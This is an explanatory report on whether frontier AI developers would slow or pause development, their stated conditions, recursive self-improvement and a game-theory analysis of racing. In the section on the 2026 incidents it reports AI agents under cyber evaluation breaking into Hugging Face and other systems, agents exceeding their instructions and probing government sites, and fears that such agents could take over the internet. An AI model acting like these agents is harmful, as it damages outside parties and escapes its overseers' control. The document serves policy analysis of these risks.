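# When leading AI developers would agree to slow or pause, and what an international framework would have to provide

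## What would it mean for AI developers to slow down or pause?

In a slowdown, AI developers deliberately reduce how fast AI capabilities improve but continue development. In a pause, they temporarily stop a defined kind of AI development, with a stated or agreed way to resume. Both proposals concern frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Since 2023, outsiders have urged these companies to pause. In September 2026, the heads of four of them publicly supported a slower pace within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

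They did not settle what "slower" would mean. Building a model takes several kinds of work, and a company can slow one while continuing the others at full speed.

### How a frontier model comes about

The process begins with research, in which staff think up changes to a model's design or training, try them on a small scale and keep what works. The description of the later stages below follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by international experts.

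A developer first collects and cleans training data, which consists of an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pretraining, the model learns from these examples as software adjusts the strengths of its internal connections whenever it makes an error. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and the resources for a leading system now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model that has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular use.

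Further training, called post-training, adapts the base model to its tasks. Staff train it on chosen examples or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters, web access and the tools that let it work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. The company can then use the system internally. It may release the system to customers later or not at all, and updates after release can add capability without repeating pretraining.

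A developer could apply a brake at any of these points.

| Stage | What a developer could hold back |
|---|---|
| Research | Computing power for experiments, or the share of the work that AI systems do |
| Pretraining | The size of the largest run, or the start of the next one |
| Later training | Reinforcement learning on the most capable models |
| Testing | Any further step until outside evaluators have finished |
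| Internal use | Staff access to a new model, above all for building its successor |
| Release | Access for customers and the public |

A developer can pause one stage of its work while the others continue. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, unveiled a model called Mythos but declined to release it publicly, saying it was too good at finding software vulnerabilities, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). Anthropic's own researchers were already using it. The company polled 130 of them in March, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much as they would have without AI, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, but research inside the company still sped up while the public went without the model.

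A cap on the size of pretraining runs would also leave much of AI development uncovered. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Outsiders also know particularly little about the systems that companies use only internally.

### Slowdown, pacing, pause and ban

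OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once suggested a literal slowdown. It wrote that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit the growth of the computing power used to create new models, a passage that the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) quotes with approval. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, could still rise under such a limit, but more slowly.

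Since September 2026, AI companies have used the word "pacing" for a slowdown meant to let safety work keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it the centre of an essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He rules out any halt to training, but asks companies to take adequate time to safeguard their models and align them, which means making them behave as intended. He also asks that outside evaluators confirm the work. One concrete form of pacing is a speed limit, which restricts how quickly a developer may use a new model to build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for speed limits in legislation. A promise to pace does not by itself specify how long the delay should be. If safety work went quickly, a company could keep the promise with hardly any delay, so the promise needs numbers before anyone can hold a company to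 it.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This pause applied to a defined activity and had a condition for ending. However, OpenAI alone judged whether it had met the condition, and rivals bound by a common pause would be unlikely to let one another do the same.

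A permanent ban would set no conditions for resuming development. The closest current proposal comes from US Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 134,000 signatories, calls for a prohibition that governments could lift once there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and strong public support for doing so. It is often mistaken for a call for a permanent ban, and in practice the difference may be small, because nobody can say when those conditions would be met, if ever.

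The difference between slowing down and pausing matters when a chief executive makes an offer. In November Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing down in the same paragraph. In June Anthropic had described a temporary pause as something it might join.

### Whose agreement would matter

Berkowitz counts four companies as the biggest AI labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Meta and Microsoft also belong in any agreement to slow down or pause, because they develop their own models and have the money and data centres to catch up if the leaders slowed down.

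China has several capable developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi). A developer that is behind can partly catch up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation cannot by itself take a follower past the leader, because it needs a stronger model to copy, but a follower with good researchers and enough chips has other ways to get ahead.

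The chips come from few suppliers, of which Nvidia is the best known. These suppliers matter to a slowdown or pause even if they train no models, because large pretraining runs cannot happen without their chips. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Nvidia joined Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at a White House meeting on frontier AI safety in September.

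A slowdown would also depend on the governments of the United States and China, because only they can compel a company that refuses and make promises to each other. The companies' willingness is therefore only part of what is needed. There was little sign of that willingness in China in September, when Berkowitz found nobody there having a comparable change of heart.

### Recursive self-improvement

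Much of the urgency in 2026 comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea back at least to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and rapidly surpass human intelligence. This was a thought experiment for decades, but in June 2026 Anthropic published measurements from inside the company.

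By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The company also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI system and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

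Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers with what the researcher had done. The best model of November 2025 did better than the human 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. In 127 other moments, where the human's move was strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. Although Claude could carry out a set experiment faster than people in the spring of 2026, people were still better at deciding which experiments were worth doing.

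Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI had voiced concern about this process in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Some readers suspected salesmanship. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, found "some marketing" in Anthropic's account along with a lot of sincere belief. Marketing is a less likely explanation for *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of competing companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It warned that automated research might push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about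 the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

While people do AI research, there is time between one model and the next to look at the results and object. If AI systems did all of the research, Anthropic expects that only the supply of computing power and the discovery of more efficient methods would limit the pace. A decision to slow down would therefore need to come earlier, and the means of carrying it out would need to exist by then. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build those means. Some things will slow the work whatever anyone decides. Human review of code, for example, has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. But the company is working to remove such bottlenecks, so it would be rash to count on them lasting.

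### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. Labs could continue working on existing systems. The letter received more than 31,000 signatures, but the labs did not stop training.

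Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because developers could not have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that developers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and what goes wrong. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could therefore greatly reduce the danger.

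This argument is persuasive about alignment research but less so about the letter's other demands. The signatories also wanted regulators with real capacity, tracking of large pools of computing power and a system of outside audits, none of which had to wait for better models. Anthropic itself observed in June 2026 that past systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and that the world does not have decades this time. Three more years of preparation would therefore have been useful.

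Amodei's other reason for changing his mind was an accident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Security teams at both companies noticed the activity, and Hugging Face stopped it on its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. The agents had also reached other companies' customers. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

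Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with the same disposition could take over the entire internet. The incident itself is strong evidence for a narrower claim, that agents can harm outsiders while a developer is still testing them, so a rule that applies only at release would have come too late. Amodei acknowledges similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic.

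### Timeline, June to November 2026

- 4 June: Anthropic publishes *When AI builds itself* and says it would expect to slow or pause if others verifiably did the same.
- July: 1,171 employees of frontier companies ask for the tools to pace automated AI research.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the breach, which had peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).
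- 18 August: OpenAI pauses frontier training efforts and moves resources to safety, as Heath reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).
- 12 September: Amodei calls for pacing; Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis back him the same day.
- Late September: OpenAI pauses training for the second time in three months, by the count in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, and on 28 September delays the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.
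- 29 September: six companies and President Trump sign a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.
- November: Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits and embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a developer with access like an employee's.

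## What conditions have the developers themselves stated?

Most offers AI companies made in 2026 are conditional commitments, which are promises to slow or pause if named others do too, usually in a way that somebody can check. Anthropic has explained its conditions at length and changed them twice. OpenAI has proposed limits of a different kind. The heads of other companies have mostly endorsed what Amodei wrote without saying what they would need from their rivals before acting on it.

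### Anthropic's offer of June 2026

In *When AI builds itself*, written for Anthropic's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. That option depends on verification, which is how one party checks that another is keeping its promise, and nobody has yet built the systems for it. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too.

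Anthropic is therefore not obliged to do anything until somebody builds the verification systems and rivals then slow down in a way those systems can detect. Favaro and Clark say developers would have to be able to confirm that others around the world had really slowed or stopped, and that no bad actor was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Catching a secret project is much harder than checking a willing participant, who can let inspectors in. Anthropic admits that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. It also admits that even detecting a run, which is easier than verifying its purpose, would be harder than with other technologies.

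A meaningful slowdown would need "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries", all stopping under the same conditions. The phrase doesn't name any labs, and "multiple" need not mean all of them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, presumed that it referred to competitors such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta. Those are all American companies, though Google DeepMind's London headquarters would supply a second country on a very literal reading. But Favaro and Clark can hardly have meant to leave out China, because they were worried about the least cautious developers catching up.

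"We expect that we would" is Anthropic's forecast of its own behaviour. If every condition were met and Anthropic did not slow down or pause, the forecast would be wrong, but the company would not have broken a commitment. Even a slight slowdown would match the forecast, because Anthropic does not say how large a slowdown or how long a pause it has in mind. Favaro and Clark think a credible pause requires specifying what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they leave all of that for later discussion.

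Anthropic asked for the ability to pause. The headline on Nolan's article, which had the company urging a global pause, goes too far. Quartz reports that Clark, speaking to CNN, compared his situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake pedal, and said that "surely at some point in the future we might want that option". Anthropic could have paused alone that same week but declined, arguing that a pause by one company would only change which company was in front.

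### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei divided his plan into steps and attached a different condition to each.

Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators without conditions, whatever other companies did, and asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei wants them to verify that a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

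Evaluators supply part of the verification that Favaro and Clark found missing in June, because an evaluator inside Anthropic could tell OpenAI whether Anthropic was keeping a promise. But evaluators don't slow AI development by themselves, and they don't help with projects that nobody has disclosed.

Amodei wants AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", which depends on the cooperation of the rest of the industry. He adds that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, mainly because competition law restricts what rivals may agree to.

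He also says this group could slow by no more than the time by which American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. Berkowitz quotes his warning that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If the lead were nine months, Amodei would accept a slowdown that delayed American companies by six months in total, but not by twelve. The condition is clear but difficult to apply, since the companies would need to agree on an estimate of the lead and keep revising it as Chinese developers advanced.

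Global coordination, the last step, depends on governments. Amodei asks the United States and other democracies to attempt it with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", and to take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance. He ranks several possible agreements by difficulty, from a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses up to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. In Amodei's November restatement, the United States would pursue this coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict the sale of advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills that Amodei supports to uphold these controls: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the controls lengthen the American lead, they also lengthen the slowdown that Amodei could accept without China.

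He does not insist on taking the steps in order, so his plan is easier to begin than the June offer, under which nothing would happen until global verification existed. Anthropic and its American rivals could slow somewhat, as far as their lead over China allowed, before China had agreed to anything.

### From agreement to law

By the end of November, Amodei wanted Congress to impose the conditions. His five-part outline for legislation would require developers to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to keep AI systems from taking over all the work of building their successors, and its last part concerns pacing in general. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that the proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to develop the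 next one. Congress could also let the government stop a training run or a release. Amodei argued that not all companies would comply unless the law required it.

The 60-to-90-day wait is the only length of time that any of these company heads has proposed. If a developer built three generations of model in a year, and each wait delayed everything after it, the developer would lose 180 to 270 days. The real loss would be smaller, because staff could continue their own work and keep using the previous model. But the waits would still add up, and under Amodei's own limit their total could not exceed the American lead.

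Anthropic would no longer need a promise from Musk or Zuckerberg if a federal law bound all of them, but it would still need some assurance about China, which Congress cannot regulate. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says he wants the federal rules to be mainly a minimum that states may exceed, and he does not want compliance alone to shield a company from liability for harm.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favor the dominant companies. He argued that big labs can absorb the plan's fixed costs, and that it would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use. The complaint has some force against audits that cost the same for every model, but less against a speed limit, because hardly any small business uses its newest model to build a successor. A law could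 also exempt small models, although safety advocates have long warned that people can download some of these and remove their guardrails.

Amodei did not ask anyone to stop Anthropic, although VandeHei and Allen describe the companies as begging to be "slowed down or stopped". He objects to a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build AI safely. A verified pause that included China would address only the first of these reasons. He therefore sounds less willing to pause than Favaro and Clark did in June, even if someone built everything they asked for. Anthropic's current offer is better read as an offer to slow down.

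Amodei wrote in a parenthesis in the November essay that Anthropic "would stop" if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. This is the essay's only promise that does not mention rivals, and it is a stronger commitment than any in the June statement. Anthropic's own leaders would decide when their belief had changed, and Amodei does not describe the evidence that would change it.

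### OpenAI

Altman wrote on 12 September that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier". He called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too. ABC News reports that he also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said that his company need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. The two leading rivals thus made much the same promise on evaluators within hours, and neither required the other to go first. This is some evidence for Amodei's theory of a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies to copy a rival's good practice. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic also speeds up the race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by trying to lead it, and that its best practice is still "woefully inadequate".

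OpenAI has become more definite about slowing down over the past year. In November 2025, it said safety research could inform the world's decision about whether "the whole field should slow development" near recursive self-improvement, but it took no position itself. In September 2026, it listed "slowing development when necessary" among the things it would do and asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

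OpenAI's fullest proposal is *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI would measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

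Amodei's proposed 60-day wait would slow every generation of models, including harmless ones. OpenAI's scheme would let a developer go as fast as it liked up to a threshold, then require it to stop until it had made its case for continuing. A developer whose safeguards were ready in advance would face no delay.

It is also unclear what OpenAI requires of its rivals. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, which sounds unconditional. But they also call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" and argue for shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. If OpenAI reached a threshold without adequate safeguards while a competitor went past it, the first statement implies that OpenAI would stop there, but the argument for shared rules suggests that it might not feel able to.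 Altman and Brockman don't say what OpenAI would do in this case, when the promise would matter most.

As Constantin points out, they also don't specify where the first limit should be, who would check on the labs or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that reuses OpenAI's title. That is a fair description of the present, because nobody has set a limit. But a rule that developers must stop when people can no longer monitor their models would be severe if somebody enforced it.

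In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a value-aligned and safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. Unlike the offers of 2026, in which a company holds back only if its rivals do too, this promise applied when a rival was ahead and required no verified agreement. But OpenAI would itself judge whether the rival was close enough and safe enough, and it would have a commercial incentive to decide that the rival was not.

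### Musk and Hassabis

Musk replied to Amodei, "Dario is right," but attached no condition and made no promise. He had signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and he announced xAI a few months later, so his agreement with a call to slow down has not been a good guide to what he does next. His reply still has some value to the other developers, because he will find it more awkward to oppose a law that requires pacing after publicly accepting the case for it.

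Hassabis has come closest to accepting a full pause, but his condition is the most demanding. At Davos in January 2026, a Bloomberg interviewer asked him whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and every country would pause too. He said he thought so. If he meant that literally, his condition would not be met if even one determined company in one small country refused to pause. He was answering a hypothetical question in a live interview, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a negotiating position. It does show that his objection in January was to pausing unilaterally.

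His reply in September was more cautious. He wrote that Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through. On 30 November he endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Almost any developer could endorse that principle without changing its schedule. He said he looked forward to working with governments "to get this balance right".

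It is also unclear whether Hassabis can commit Google to a slowdown. He chairs Google DeepMind and is the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, but when the White House wanted a signature in September, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave it. Pichai would also have to accept the cost of a slowdown, and Hassabis's posts do not oblige him to.

Two months before Amodei's first essay, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, they agreed on independent testing and on a body led by the United States, but disagreed about Washington's role in it. The three developers that said the most about outside checking and pacing were therefore all calling for outside checking before the talk of pacing began.

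### Microsoft, Meta and the Chinese developers

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said around the beginning of December that "there is no path forward without regulation". *Top AI companies call for safety measures* (Revell, 2026) had already listed Microsoft with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies raising alarms about safety. Suleyman's remark makes government action a condition of progress in general, but leaves open whether Microsoft would slow down if the others did. Microsoft was not among the six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September.

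Meta did sign the accord. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the ceremony about multiple layers of auditing and controls and the public's need to trust that the technology works as intended, Open Magazine reports. Mascellino describes the layers: controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new regulatory requirements.

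A company could comply with every layer of the accord and still train its next model as fast as its chips allowed. The accord is modestly useful to a slowdown because Meta and xAI have now accepted in principle that an outsider may look at their controls, and any agreement on pace would need at least that. An external auditor who tests controls still has less access than an embedded evaluator with a badge and a laptop.

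Some people inside Meta have gone further than Zuckerberg. Shengjia Zhao, whom Meta made chief scientist of its superintelligence lab in 2025, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which has 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies. Its signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow unilaterally. One added that pacing "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

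Anthropic, Hassabis and the employees all set the condition that more than one country take part, but no developer in China, the country they have most in mind, has made a comparable offer. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. The commitments covered matters such as testing, data security and transparency, but did not include a promise to slow down.

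### Clauses in the companies' safety policies

The same companies have written their rivals into their internal safety policies, and there the effect is usually to loosen a restriction.

Developers started with a stricter commitment. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to set thresholds for severe risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The promise did not depend on what anyone else did. However, each company chose its own thresholds and wrote its own policy for applying them.

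Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best known of these policies. Its central commitment was never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. A footnote in the October 2024 version made an exception. If another developer were about to pass a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would then add little to the danger. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

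In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central commitment. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training while competitors continued. Nolan writes that the new policy commits the company to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. Time magazine, which reported the change, found one remaining promise to delay development, which applies if Anthropic's leaders both consider the company ahead in the race and think the risk of catastrophe is significant.

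Amodei's ceiling in September also assumes that only a developer with a lead is in a position to slow. But under this policy, a company level with its rivals or just behind them has no duty to delay, however dangerous its own model looks. If every developer adopted the rule, it would bind at most one at any time, and that developer could avoid the duty by deciding that the race was close.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tracks and what safeguards they require. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also commits to keeping its safeguards more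 protective than the other developer's.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework contains a similar but looser condition. The company argued that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them, and that its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not list steps it would have to take before invoking this condition.

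Under its February 2025 policy, Meta would stop developing a model that could "uniquely" enable a catastrophe if it could not reduce the risk. The policy has no explicit clause about competitors, but once a competitor has released a model that enables the same attack, Meta's model is no longer unique. A careless release by one company could therefore remove Meta's duty to stop. Microsoft's framework, from the same month, is the plainest of the group. If the company finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate, it will pause development and deployment until it can.

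These exceptions can be reasonably defended on the grounds that a company does little for the world's safety by withholding a dangerous capability that is already freely available. This argument is strongest for misuse, since an attacker needs only one supplier with weak safeguards. It is weak for loss of control, because another uncontrolled system adds danger even if one already exists.

When one company uses its exception, it can also give others more reason to use theirs. If one developer released a model with poor safeguards and OpenAI lowered its own to slightly above that level, a third company could point to two competitors instead of one. OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than the worst competitor prevents a complete collapse, but OpenAI could lower its safeguards further if that competitor's got worse. An agreement on pace would have to override such exceptions. Otherwise,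 a single company outside the agreement could lead everyone within it to loosen their safeguards.

### The conditions side by side

| Developer | What it would slow | Who else must act | What proof it wants | How binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability gains, especially the use of new models to build successors | Developers near the frontier in several countries; Congress, for a common US rule | Embedded evaluators, and a way to expose secret projects | A forecast about itself; the evaluators have already started |
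| OpenAI | Progress beyond successive capability thresholds | Every frontier lab, under shared rules | A showing of sufficient safeguards, to a judge not yet named | A declared principle, with no threshold or penalty |
| Google DeepMind | Possibly all frontier development | Every company and country, by Hassabis's answer in January | Not stated | Personal remarks by its chair |
| SpaceXAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | One sentence of agreement from Musk |
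| Microsoft | Models whose risks it cannot mitigate | Governments, through regulation | Not stated | A company policy that it can rewrite |
| Meta | Models that uniquely enable a catastrophe | Nobody, but a rival's release can cancel the duty | Audits of its controls, under the accord | A company policy and a voluntary accord |
| Chinese developers | Nothing, apart from Zhipu's pledge in Seoul | Not stated | Not stated | Voluntary |

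Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want their competitors to slow or pause with them, and want someone outside the companies to verify it. They also look to governments, but for different things. Anthropic's Amodei needs a law to bind domestic rivals and diplomacy to include China, while OpenAI's Altman has said his company can begin without either.

The developers' conditions are partly compatible. An agreement among the American developers would meet the terms Amodei stated in September if it put evaluators inside each company and delayed development by less than the American lead over China. It might also meet OpenAI's terms if the developers added capability thresholds. It would involve fewer countries than Anthropic wanted in June, and it would fall far short of the universal pause that Hassabis was asked about in January. The developers have therefore said enough to start negotiating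 a modest slowdown, which needs much less agreement than a pause.

The developers could not complete a deal from their stated conditions, because too much of the wording has no agreed meaning. None of them has said how far behind a company may be and still count as "near the frontier". With a three-month margin the group might be entirely American, while a one-year margin would bring in several Chinese developers and perhaps some companies that have yet to train a large model. A wide definition better protects every member against being overtaken, but it also lets more companies hold up the deal.

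No company has said what it would do if another one cheated. Under Anthropic's June wording, its reason to hold back would disappear as soon as a rival stopped holding back, so it would presumably resume at full speed. It might instead wait for an adjudicator or give the rival a few weeks to explain itself. An evaluator who found a suspicious training run would need to know which of these applied, because the other signatories would want to know within days whether they were still bound.

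## Why would a developer that sees the danger not slow down alone?

In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and warned prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company doesn't intend to slow down alone.

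These positions are consistent if slowing alone would hurt Anthropic a lot and protect the world only a little. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that is true.

### The arithmetic of slowing alone

Suppose a developer must either slow down or race, and its rivals face the same choice. The illustrative scores below show how much the developer likes each of the four possible outcomes, counting both its profits and the danger.

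| | Rivals slow | Rivals race |
|---|---|---|
| The developer slows | a = 10 | c = 0 |
| The developer races | d = 7 | b = 4 |

Assume that b is greater than c, so a developer whose rivals are racing would rather race too. If d is also greater than a, racing is the better choice whatever the rivals do. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Every developer races and gets b, although all of them would prefer a. Trust doesn't help, because a developer that was certain its rivals would hold back would still do better by racing.

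In the table a is greater than d, which makes it an assurance game: the developer wants to slow if the others do. Let p be the chance that they will. Slowing is then worth pa + (1 − p)c on average, and racing is worth pd + (1 − p)b. Slowing is at least as good when p(a − d) is no less than (1 − p)(b − c), or

p ≥ (b − c) / ((a − d) + (b − c)).

With these numbers, the threshold is 4/7, or about 57%. A developer that puts the chance at 50% will race, even though it would most like everyone to slow.

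The requirement is harder to meet with several rivals. Suppose there are three, all of them must comply, and each decides independently. The developer then has to believe that each will comply with a probability of at least 0.83, since 0.83 cubed is about 0.57. With six rivals, that probability rises to 0.91. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because developers watch one another and react to the same news. If the three rivals were certain to act alike, a probability of 0.57 would be enough.

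Anthropic's Jared Kaplan had a very low p in mind when he told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* repeats the remark. When p is near zero, the developer is only comparing c with b.

Seeing the danger more clearly does not necessarily change that comparison. A catastrophe caused by a rival would also hurt the cautious developer, so greater danger lowers both b and c, and the gap between them may stay as wide as before. Greater danger also lowers d, because a developer that races while others slow can still cause the catastrophe itself. Recognizing the danger can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each developer would slow down if the others did but does not want to go first.

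### What a framework would change

A framework can change the payoffs as well as the trust. If inspectors detect racing quickly, a developer that finds itself slowing alone can soon resume, so it loses less and c rises, say, from 0 to 3. The threshold then falls to 1/(3 + 1), or 0.25, and each of three independent rivals needs to be trustworthy with a probability of only 0.63. How quickly inspectors must detect racing is harder to determine, because it depends on what the parties do over many rounds.

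Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12, perhaps because the winner expects to dominate the market. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Quick detection of this kind can't change that, because c doesn't matter when d is greater than a, but a penalty can. If a developer that races while others slow expects to lose 5, d falls from 12 to 7 and the game is an assurance game again. An expected loss of 5 could come from a fine of 10 with a 50% chance of getting caught.

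| Situation | a | b | c | d | Chance that rivals slow must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Quick detection | 10 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.25 |
| Large prize for racing alone | 10 | 4 | 0 | 12 | No chance is high enough |
| Large prize, expected penalty of 5 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 0.57 |

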